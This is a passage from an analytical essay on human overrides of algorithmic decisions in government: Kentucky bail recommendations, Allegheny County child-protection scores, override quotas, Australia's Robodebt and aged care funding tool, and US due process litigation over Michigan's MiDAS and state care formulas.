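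Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these cases with high-risk ones before and after the change. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of that rise came because judges were newly required to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had already done in about 80% of cases. The recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

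The most telling cases involve people charged with minor offences who had no convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the algorithm gave her no new information. The share of decisions without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group.

Albright argues that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge. A judge who releases a man on her own judgement takes the blame if he kills someone, but she can share it if the state recommended releasing him. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) make a similar point with a theoretical model in which a recommendation becomes a default and decision-makers are worse off for departing from it. Kentucky's judges may also have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted them to do, which would be closer to obedience than self-protection.

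Other evidence supports the idea that blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, although the algorithm was no more reliable then. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. In Virginia, a separate risk score for sex offenders permitted longer sentences for those at high risk and offered no reductions for the rest, but sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political blame for leniency.

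An agency could reduce this pressure by showing officials the score without a recommendation, or by protecting them from punishment when a reasonable override turns out badly. Kentucky's experience also suggests that when officials are too harsh because they fear blame, a recommendation to be lenient can relieve them of some of that blame.

### Child-protection workers in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score for the family and decide whether the county should investigate. Lee and colleagues summarise two studies of these workers, both more encouraging than the bail research.

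Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) examined cases in which the county's system had displayed an incorrect risk estimate. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in these cases, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. This resembles laboratory tests in which psychologists plant errors, except that these errors were accidental and involved real families. In the formula's terms, the workers' *d* was higher than their *f*.

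The workers had an advantage over the bail judges, because an incorrectly displayed score can clash with what a worker has just heard on the phone and read in the family's records. The bail algorithm's scores were calculated correctly from a limited set of facts, and to improve on them, a judge had to predict a stranger's behaviour better than a statistical formula could. People may be fairly good at noticing a score that makes no sense for a particular family but still poor at adjusting one that is roughly right.

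Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that child-protection workers reduced a racial disparity that an algorithm would have produced. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but it was 9% when workers used their own judgement. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers made better decisions, since they could have narrowed it by missing Black children in danger or by investigating white families without cause.

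Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's finding that judges were more likely to override the recommended default with harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Across the two places, neither human judgement nor software consistently corrected the other's bias.

### How many overrides to allow

If some overrides help and others do harm, an agency might want to limit them. Most research treats each override as a separate choice, but *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) examines how an official should use a limited number of them. In its example, caseworkers at a homelessness service can move a household from an emergency shelter to scarce transitional housing. The default rule gives the place to the most vulnerable household, although another might benefit more.

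In the model, a caseworker has a fixed number of overrides for a period. In each case, she compares what she would gain by overriding now with the value of keeping the override for later. Suppose she has one override left for her last two cases. In half of all cases the default is already best, so overriding would gain nothing, and in the other half an override is worth 8 points of welfare to the household. Saving it for the last case is therefore worth 4 points on average, so she should use it now if she sees a gain of 8.

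Now suppose the gains are less even. Half of cases still offer nothing, 45% offer a gain of 2 and 5% offer a gain of 62, perhaps because a family is in immediate danger. The average is still 4 points, but she should now pass up a gain of 2 and save the override in case the last household is in danger. She would use it on the first case only 5% of the time, down from 50%. How often she should override depends on whether a few cases are far more important than the rest. Pokharel and colleagues prove for a broad class of distributions that the size of the gains does not affect this rate, since multiplying every gain by ten also multiplies the value of waiting by ten.

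Records from St. Louis fit part of the model. Caseworkers used overrides to assign people to a type of housing more often when places had recently opened there. They also made more overrides on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that.

The model takes the number of overrides as given, so it cannot be used to work out what that number should be. It also assumes that the caseworker correctly judges how much a household would gain and never makes things worse by overriding. Most of the bail judges did not meet that standard, so they might do better with fewer overrides, provided they gave up the worst ones first.

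An agency could look for the right limit on overrides by having officials record how confident they are in each one, then checking a random sample of the least confident. The limit is too tight if even these usually improve the outcome, and too loose if more than half are wrong and the errors are about equally serious. For bail, the check would also have to account for unobserved outcomes.

A fixed quota would cause legal trouble in many offices. Suppose Maria's benefits officer may make ten overrides a month and has used them all by the 20th. The nurse's letter arrives on the 21st. Refusing to act on it because ten other cases came first would have nothing to do with whether stopping Maria's payment was unreasonable, and a court could well find that the quota had fettered the officer's discretion. The quota would also be hard to reconcile with the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in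 *State v. Loomis*, which let judges consider a risk score at sentencing so long as it did not determine the sentence. Transitional housing is different because the number of places is limited.

Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to override the score in some decisions. This makes overriding harder without ruling it out, though a tired worker may let a wrong score stand to avoid the paperwork. An agency could also restrict overrides only for officials whose overrides do harm, and Angelova and colleagues raise the question of how to constrain the least skilled. However, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them, even with more than three years of cases.

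## Robodebt and the aged care assessment tool in Australia

Two Australian programmes have given officials much less discretion than American bail judges, who can override a risk score and often do. Under the debt recovery scheme popularly known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government demanded money from welfare recipients based on computer calculations that often no official had checked. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has set older people's home-care funding since November 2025. A trained assessor still interviews each person but has to accept the funding level the software produces.

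### How averaging created debts

Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, calculates many payments fortnightly. Recipients report what they earned in each two-week period, and the payment falls as their earnings rise. But employers report yearly totals to the tax office. Comparing the two records can expose real overpayments. If a man told Centrelink he had earned nothing in a year when an employer paid him $40,000, an official has good reason to ask questions. But his entitlement depends on which fortnights he earned the money in, and the yearly total does not show that.

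Robodebt filled the gap by spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose Daniel earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13, when he earns nothing. The tax office records a total of $26,000, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200. Daniel correctly received $600 each time. With an income of $1,000 he would have been entitled to only $200, so the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid him by $400 in each of 13 fortnights. It bills him for $5,200, though he reported his income truthfully and owes nothing.

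Averaging also understates what Daniel earned while he was working, but this doesn't help him because he wasn't claiming then. Even if he had kept his Centrelink claim open all year, averaging would have produced a false debt of $2,600. He would have received nothing in the 13 fortnights he worked and $600 in each of the other 13, or $7,800 in total. Under averaging, he would have been entitled to only $200 in each of the 26 fortnights, or $5,200.

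Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and with some patterns of earnings it errs in the recipient's favour. But it is least reliable for casual and seasonal workers, who often claim unemployment benefits, whereas people with steady full-time wages seldom do.

### Who had to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated mismatches themselves and could require an employer to hand over pay records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. After the government launched an online version in 2016, the system sent up to 20,000 letters a week.

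A letter told the recipient that her records did not match and asked her to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from a job she had left years earlier, the system averaged her income and raised a debt. Confirming the figure could also lead to a debt. Daniel might well confirm, correctly, that he had earned $26,000 that year, without knowing that the system would spread the money over fortnights when he was unemployed.

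Robodebt required people to provide evidence that they didn't owe money, whereas the government had previously needed evidence that they did. The agency also stopped routinely using its own power to get that evidence from employers. The scheme saved labour by shifting the work of checking to people who had no staff, no legal powers and sometimes no fixed address.

In the class action that followed, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 of them.

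### Why the debts were unlawful

The scheme's legal basis failed in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized to pay a debt calculated by averaging her income. The government conceded, and the Federal Court declared that the averaged figure could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money. The same would have been true if a clerk had calculated the average by hand, because social security law required evidence of what a person earned in the relevant fortnights. An average is not such evidence unless something else shows that the earnings were steady.

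The government announced refunds in 2020, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement that added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle an appeal that relied on evidence from a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, held after the first settlement.

That inquiry, led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on averaging would not fit the legislation. The proposal to cabinet in 2015 nevertheless said the law did not need to change. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that was just as unfavourable, and the department never had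 it finalised.

Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed Centrelink's decisions, ruled from March 2017 onwards that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal against his rulings might have produced a public precedent, but the department did not appeal and carried on averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with averaged debts could not find them. Citron's case for spending more on hearings assumes that an agency will fix a flaw for everyone once one claimant has exposed it, but the department accepted each loss without changing its method for others.

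The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into the scheme more than once. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2021) quotes a later report listing the complaints the office had examined, including poor communication, missing records, slow reassessments, interest charges and bankruptcy. These complaints are about how an agency collects debts, but many of the people complaining did not owe any.

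### Could automation bias explain Robodebt?

In the online version of Robodebt, nobody at the agency had to look at Daniel's case before he received his bill, so there was no overseer who could have shown automation bias.

Officers applied averaging by hand in the early phase of the scheme, and later versions brought staff back into parts of the process. Some of them may have trusted the figures and others plainly did not, but more scepticism would not have changed their instructions. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 to explain what was wrong with the debts, and the scheme continued for almost three more years.

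The evidence does not really support the claim that senior officials trusted the computer too much. They had received written legal advice that the method was doubtful, and a growing number of tribunal decisions had gone against it. The government had also already counted the savings in its budget. People in that position can make bad decisions without any special faith in machines.

### From an interview to a funding level

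The aged care tool has a firmer legal basis than Robodebt, and it determines how much help people receive rather than how much they must repay. It is used for Support at Home, a programme that pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with showering. The programme has eight ongoing funding levels, worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year.

An assessor interviews the older person, enters the answers into the IAT, and may also use some of its 11 built-in clinical tests, such as those for memory or mobility. According to talking points that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the algorithm first takes into account what the person can do, then how far they already get the help they need, and then "compounding factors" that make their care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities. From these it calculates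 a funding level or classifies the person as ineligible for ongoing support at home.

Suppose Joan and Ruth are both 84 and neither can shower or shop alone. Joan's daughter lives with her and helps every day, while Ruth lives by herself. The algorithm would treat more of Ruth's needs as unmet, which should count towards a higher level. If Joan also has dementia, the gap might narrow or reverse. The size of that effect depends on equations that the department derived from data about other people.

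A separate algorithm decides how urgently each person needs the funding. According to The Weekly Source (2026), a trade publication, 100,191 people were waiting on 31 March 2026 for a package at their approved level, and another 98,606 were waiting for an assessment. A mistake in the priority category could therefore leave someone who has been approved for the right package without help at home for months.

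An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision. Neither the delegate nor the assessor who gathered the facts may choose a different funding level from the one the tool produces, although their separate roles look like decision support on an organisation chart. If Ruth's assessor thinks she needs level 4 and the tool produces level 3, Ruth gets level 3, which is about A$8,000 a year less.

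### How the override disappeared

The department trialled the IAT's questions for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then asked Taylor Fry, a firm of actuaries, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. In its review, which is among the released documents, the firm treated the possibility of keeping a human decision-maker as an important condition of its opinion. It did not examine whether the system would work well enough without one. It also advised running such a system for a time without letting it affect anyone's funding.

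Taylor Fry also noted gaps in the data. Assessors had used the incontinence and depression scales in fewer than 3% of cases, probably because few people met the criteria for them. They had rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Such gaps are fairly ordinary in a pilot study, but they matter more if no one can later correct a result that underrates a person's dementia.

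The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing later learned the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The change covered both funding level and priority, and took effect on 1 November 2025. Assessors seem not to have known for much of the time between the decision and the change. Commentary from HelloCare (2026) says they had been told they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final version a betrayal of the group's intentions.

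The released emails show that officials were still working out the details less than two weeks before the launch, exchanging example cases and comments on draft instructions. On 19 October, one warned that the draft would "still run into the authority issue". The department has blacked out the legal advice and most of the internal debate, so the file records its official reasons more fully than its private ones.

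Those reasons were legal authority and consistency. According to the talking points, the criteria for each level under section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 are prescriptive and leave no room to approve a different level. The department also wanted people with similar needs to receive the same funding. One prepared question, more candid than the answers, began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asked how anyone would know that the algorithm was right. The suggested answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors would use their judgement when completing the form, and that the department would monitor the results.

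The software still had an override button, which assessors could use to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department planned to monitor use of the button and raise any improper overrides with the assessors' employers, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. There was also no exception for Indigenous Australians, for whom the department recommended culturally appropriate tests within the tool.

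The department reads the aged care rules as never having given assessors a discretion that a manual could unlawfully fetter, whereas the statute in Maria's case did. That makes the arrangement easier to defend in court and harder for an individual assessor to resist. It also means the department cannot fix the problem by rewriting its manual, because the government chose to put the criteria in the rules.

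### Complaints and reviews

An older person or her registered supporter has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider a funding level. Many of the people assessed are frail or have dementia, and someone who has just waited months for help may not want to dispute the result. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many people were unhappy with it.

In 2026 Aged Care Guide, a consumer publication, gave the outcomes of 541 requests:

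| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing to ask | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions on which they ruled. That is a high figure for a process that is supposed to be consistent, although it is not the tool's error rate, because people with the strangest results had the most reason to complain. If reviewers are bound by the same criteria as assessors, they would normally need to find a fault in the form's answers before they could change the level. Ruth's review may then succeed because the assessor recorded her situation badly. If the assessor recorded it perfectly, the review may fail even though the algorithm gave a poor result.

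The other 317 requests ended without a ruling. The 102 from people without standing may include some from sons and daughters who weren't registered supporters. Some of the 215 withdrawn requests could have come from people who received a satisfactory explanation, and others from people who gave up, went into residential care or died. The totals don't distinguish between these cases, and it would be worthwhile for the department to find out.

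The Ombudsman announced an investigation into the automated assessments in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission voiced its support on 22 April (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). Aged Care Guide reports that 21 federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight, and that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel on aged care, compared the tool to Robodebt. On 19 August the Greens, the conservative Coalition and crossbench senators backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to People with Disability Australia's *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments*. Such a motion expresses the Senate's opinion and does not change the law.

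### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman published its findings on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the office found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace the system's result, even if they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell from the available information how the system turned answers into outcomes.

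The Ombudsman also assessed the tool against the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations. One called for a way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and publication of the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. Another called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The Ombudsman found that the department had complied with neither.

Officials had thought about this before the launch. The email of 19 October 2025 discusses "Rec 17.1", the first of those recommendations in the inquiry's report, and argues that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". Both descriptions are defensible. A statistician could read the algorithm's rules and equations, unlike those of many machine-learning systems. But the email also acknowledges that the legal rules set out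 only the first two layers and omit the equations for the compounding factors, and outsiders cannot examine even a simple formula if the department keeps it to itself.

The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, just before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a result. That is a sensible test, because if Ruth's daughter could enter the assessor's answers into a public calculator, she would learn whether her quarrel was with the formula (if she got level 3) or whether there had been a mistake (if she got level 4).

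The Ombudsman's finding concerns unreasonable administration. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one, so the finding is not evidence that the tool is less accurate than assessors would be.

An expert commentary in Aged Care Insite points out that each of the tool's 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. If each test were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. This is a worst case, because assessors use only the tests they think a person needs, an error in one test may not alter the funding level, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Critics therefore can't show from the tool's design alone that it must be inaccurate. The commentary's stronger point is that nobody has studied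 how well the results predict the services people go on to need, so neither critics nor supporters can say how good the tool is.

The extent of testing is similarly disputed. Aged Care Guide reports that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch, while the department cites the 22,000 assessments from 2023 and the more than 200,000 from 2024–25 that it used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman's report helps reconcile these claims by noting that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. The department had tested the questions on many people, but not the arrangement it introduced, in which the current algorithm's answer was final.

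### The government's defence

The government has a reasonable argument for consistency. If assessors rely on their judgement, Ruth's funding may depend on whether her assessor is generous or strict, and articulate families may get more than people who don't like to complain.

But a fixed formula removes only part of the inconsistency. It ensures that the same answers always lead to the same funding. Two assessors may still disagree about whether Ruth can shower with "some" help or needs "a lot", and the algorithm will then give her a different level for each assessment.

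Limited funding is a reasonable argument for restricting overrides. An assessor sees the person in front of her and not the 100,000 people in the queue, so she would probably raise people's levels more often than she lowered them. If assessors raised one person in ten from level 3 to level 4, it would cost about A$80 million a year for every 100,000 people assessed, enough to pay for about 3,600 people at level 3. If the budget were fixed, those people would wait longer. This is a reason to limit overrides or give them a separate budget, but not to ban them, because some people in the queue presumably need help less urgently than someone the algorithm has badly underrated.

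Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, has also defended the tool. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's transcript *Minister Butler, doorstop* (2026), he said it was about "more equitable and more efficient outcomes", and that the government had reduced waiting times and improved accuracy. The queue for assessment seems to have shortened. In *Aged care single assessment system*, the federal audit office (ANAO) counted about 113,150 people waiting in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. By the end of March the number waiting was about 13% lower, if the two sources count in the same way.

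However, the ban on overrides can't have contributed much to that, because an assessor still has to visit Ruth, ask the questions and fill in the form, and an override would add only a few minutes. Merging the old assessment services and awarding new contracts seem more likely causes. The claim about accuracy is harder to accept, since the government has not published an error rate for the tool.

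The department is right that assessors still matter. A good one notices that Ruth says she cooks every day but has nothing in her fridge, and records her abilities accordingly. But at the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the tool and it took no account of their qualitative input. That was a little unfair to skilled assessors, but he identified the limit on what they can do. If Ruth's difficulty fits none of the tool's questions, even a good description of it from her assessor will not change her funding.

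An assessor who knows that Ruth needs more help can change "some" to "a lot" and see whether the level rises. The department allows corrections of genuine errors within 42 days, but it is not always clear whether an assessor is correcting an answer or adjusting it to get a result. Colorado's benefits workers entered false data when their system left them no legitimate way to disagree. Nobody has shown that Australian assessors do this, but a rule that forbids open disagreement gives them a reason to. False answers would also spoil the data that the department needs to improve the algorithm.

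As with Robodebt, automation bias is the wrong explanation. Some assessors may well trust the IAT too much, but even sceptical assessors who checked everything would have to accept its result, so Ruth would still get level 3.

### Proposals to restore human judgement

The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. A month later, a Senate committee that had been examining Support at Home since November 2025 reached a similar view, recommending that clinicians be able to override the algorithms (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026).

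Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, has introduced a bill in the Senate to restore the override. The government does not control the Senate, as the August motion showed, but it has a majority in the House of Representatives, which must also pass the bill for it to become law.

The government prefers a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. How much this helps will depend mainly on how "exceptional" is interpreted. Someone with a rare disease that worsens quickly might qualify, but Ruth, who is one level too low for reasons her assessor could easily explain, might not, even though there are probably far more people like her. She would also have to know about the review and request it after the decision, whereas an override would let the assessor correct the result before she saw it.

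As with the bail algorithms, an override would not necessarily make the decisions more accurate, and nobody has measured how often the IAT is wrong or how well assessors can spot its errors. Restoring the override would also make automation bias possible. Assessors who have spent more than a year accepting every result may keep doing so, particularly if an override means writing a justification that their employer will have to discuss with the department.

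The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could collect the missing evidence without waiting for Parliament. They could ask assessors to record the level they would choose for each person in a random sample before seeing the tool's result, and have a panel of clinicians classify the same people without seeing either the assessors' choices or the tool's results. That would show how often the tool is wrong and whether the assessors would have done better.

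## Court challenges to automated benefits and no-fly lists in the United States

American states may not take a person's property without due process, and since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970 the courts have treated welfare benefits as a kind of property. If software is eroding due process, the cases should show judges excusing procedures they would once have condemned, or condemning them too late to do much good. Judges have occasionally excused such procedures, but much more often they have condemned them too late.

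According to the American disability rights organisation DREDF, claimants challenging automated benefits decisions have mainly used three arguments (*How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights*, 2021). The first is a due process claim that the state cut their benefits without proper notice, explanation or standards. The second is that the agency adopted its software without the public notice and comment that new rules require. The third relies on disability law and is used when a cut is so deep that it may force someone into an institution. The choice of argument affects what a claimant gets by winning.

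### Applying the Mathews test to a benefit cut

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it thought his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He disputed one point by letter, but the agency stopped his benefits, and he could have a hearing only afterwards. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to two that these procedures satisfied due process.

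In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court weighed three things: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly deprive someone of that interest, together with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the expense of those safeguards. Eldridge's claim was weaker than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits did not depend on poverty, and he would get back pay if he won. The decision about his benefits also depended mostly on medical reports, and doctors can explain their findings well enough in writing.

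But the justices relied on the safeguards in the written procedure, which let recipients see the evidence and the agency's provisional reasons and respond before their benefits stopped. An agency that automates the decision and drops those steps can hardly cite Eldridge's case in its defence.

Suppose Helen cannot get out of bed alone and receives 50 hours of home care a week. A nurse records her condition on a form, an algorithm cuts her care to 28 hours, and the state sends her a letter stating only the new number. Her interest is stronger than Eldridge's in Mathews v. Eldridge, because the state can repay money later but cannot provide care for days that have passed. The risk of error is also higher, since she cannot correct a wrong answer on a form she has never seen. Printing the answers and their effect on her hours would cost very little, as the computer already stores them. Continuing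 the other 22 hours a week for four weeks while she replied would cost $1,760 at $20 an hour.

The test therefore clearly favours giving Helen an explanation. It less clearly requires a full hearing before every cut, which could be expensive if the state were reassessing thousands of people. Regulations settle much of this for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. As Counsel Stack's *Elder v. Putnam* sets out, the state must give at least ten days' notice and, if the person appeals in time, continue the benefits until the hearing.

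### How Michigan's computer found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS opened an investigation when a former employer objected to a claim, or when a claimant's pay did not seem to match her benefits. It compared the two by spreading each quarter's income evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt later did with annual income. The dissent in the Sixth Circuit's 2023 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.* points out that wages from a new job in March could therefore make a January claim look improper.

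Unlike Robodebt, which only calculated overpayments, MiDAS also decided whether claimants had lied. It sent them a questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Answering "no" to the first question made no difference. Claimants were found to have committed fraud if they chose "I needed the money" for the second question or failed to reply in time, usually within ten days. Some other answers led to a finding of honest mistake, and only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process. Federal investigators reported that most of the automated fraud findings were against people who had not replied.

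Courts require proof that a summons was delivered before they rule against someone for ignoring it. Michigan's system searched back six years, so many recipients of its questionnaire had moved or stopped checking their online accounts, and the agency made no effort to find current addresses. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and others were never sent. The questionnaire did not contain the word "fraud". After a finding of fraud, the claimant was supposed to receive three letters, two of them with the same title. State auditors found that over 90% of calls to the telephone number on the letters went unanswered.

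The penalty could be four times the benefits, plus interest. Patti Cahoo was billed $7,095 for the benefits and $28,380 for the penalty because she had not answered a questionnaire on her online account. Her case is more complicated than the usual summaries of MiDAS suggest. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* records that an employee had opened the fraud case after her former employer objected, and that Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.

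The same opinion describes advice from CSG, a consulting firm that helped manage the project. CSG suggested that the computer only recommend decisions and that an examiner review them, though an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. The agency instead chose full automation, so staff no longer made the decisions.

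### Error rates with and without staff

In August 2017, Michigan published the results of a review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had started and then referred to an investigator. The better-known 93% reversal rate comes from an earlier batch of more than 20,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017).

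Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. Most of them had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS had no way to find out what claimants intended, so it was worse at detecting lies than at detecting overpayments.

The error rate was half as high in cases that investigators handled, which suggests that some human involvement was better than none. But those cases may have been different to begin with, so the investigators may not deserve credit for the whole difference. Staff who made fraud findings also used the same decision rules as the computer, including the rule that silence meant fraud, and an investigator could apply that rule without trusting the computer. The comparison therefore does not show how well staff would have done if the agency had let them judge a claimant's honesty for themselves.

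Appeals had settled another 4,955 cases from the same period, about 7% of all the fraud findings. The rest stood until the state reviewed them. Most of the accused had never used the right of appeal, which lawyers for the agency's supervisors later cited as a safeguard.

### What the Michigan lawsuits achieved

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. According to a 2021 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a federal official then warned the agency's director that such a finding "may not be made by an automated system", and she replied that she could find no rule against it. The state settled an early lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection and review the automated findings. Michigan later passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

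Cahoo and others sued officials and contractors in federal court in 2017. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right so clearly established that any reasonable official would have known of it. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim proceed. The court reasoned that if the state had cut off benefits and seized tax refunds without a prior hearing, as the complaint alleged, *Goldberg* and similar cases had already made that unlawful, even when the state used a new computer system.

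Four years later the same court ruled for the two remaining supervisors. A lower court had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, because whether each person had received notice had to be decided individually. That left four people, none of whom had had ongoing benefits cut off. The agency had sent them notices, allowed 30 days to appeal, and waited months or years before taking their money. The majority found no earlier case that clearly condemned such a procedure. It agreed that letting a computer find fraud made no sense, but wrote that it would have decided the same way if staff had run the whole process.

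That even-handedness helped claimants in 2019 but hurt them in 2023. The rules on notice developed when officials sent letters about particular cases. A computer can send tens of thousands of accusations to old addresses overnight, and a court that examines four of them may find each one defensible. The dissenting judge thought that the plaintiffs lost their rights when the computer found them guilty, and that a later appeal therefore could not make up for the missing notice.

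Grant Bauserman had more success in the state courts. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had demanded $19,910 from him and took his tax refund in June 2015, even though he had protested on time. He sued on 9 September, and on 30 September the agency declared its findings against him void. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test, which she thought ruled out damages in this case.

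The ruling assumed that Bauserman's allegations were true, and the state settled for $20 million before the plaintiffs had to prove them. A judge approved the deal in January 2024, and about 3,200 people shared the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all recover more than they had lost. The agency put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, but Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the class covered only those who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard. Many of the others had already received refunds or had never paid, though a fraud accusation can also harm people who lose no money.

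### Two ways to challenge a care formula

Arkansas had relied on nurses to judge how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. It then gave the decision to an algorithm, which sorted people into groups based on an assessment. Plaintiffs alleged that their hours fell by 43% on average. *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration* (Yeung, 2022) mentions a person with an amputated foot whom the system classed as having "no foot problems" and therefore as needing less help.

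The lawsuit succeeded on procedural grounds. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the cuts for the plaintiffs. In May 2018 a trial judge barred the algorithm altogether until the department adopted it properly, because the department had not given the public adequate notice of the new rule (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). The judge did not have to decide whether the algorithm gave people enough care.

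Within days the department had obtained approval for an emergency rule that used the same method. The trial judge held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court decided that the emergency rule was valid and did not breach his order (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). One dissenting justice thought the department had circumvented the order by going to the legislature. A claimant who wins on rule-making grounds gets a public debate about the formula, which may be valuable, but the agency can still keep the formula afterwards.

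In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho adults with developmental disabilities challenged, on constitutional grounds, a formula that set their individual care budgets. The state had reduced some budgets without explaining why and at first treated the formula as a trade secret. A federal judge ordered the state to stop the reductions until it gave proper notice, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2015. In 2016 the judge ruled that the notices were inadequate and that the formula itself was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Its designers had discarded much of the historical data as incomplete or implausible and built the formula on what remained.

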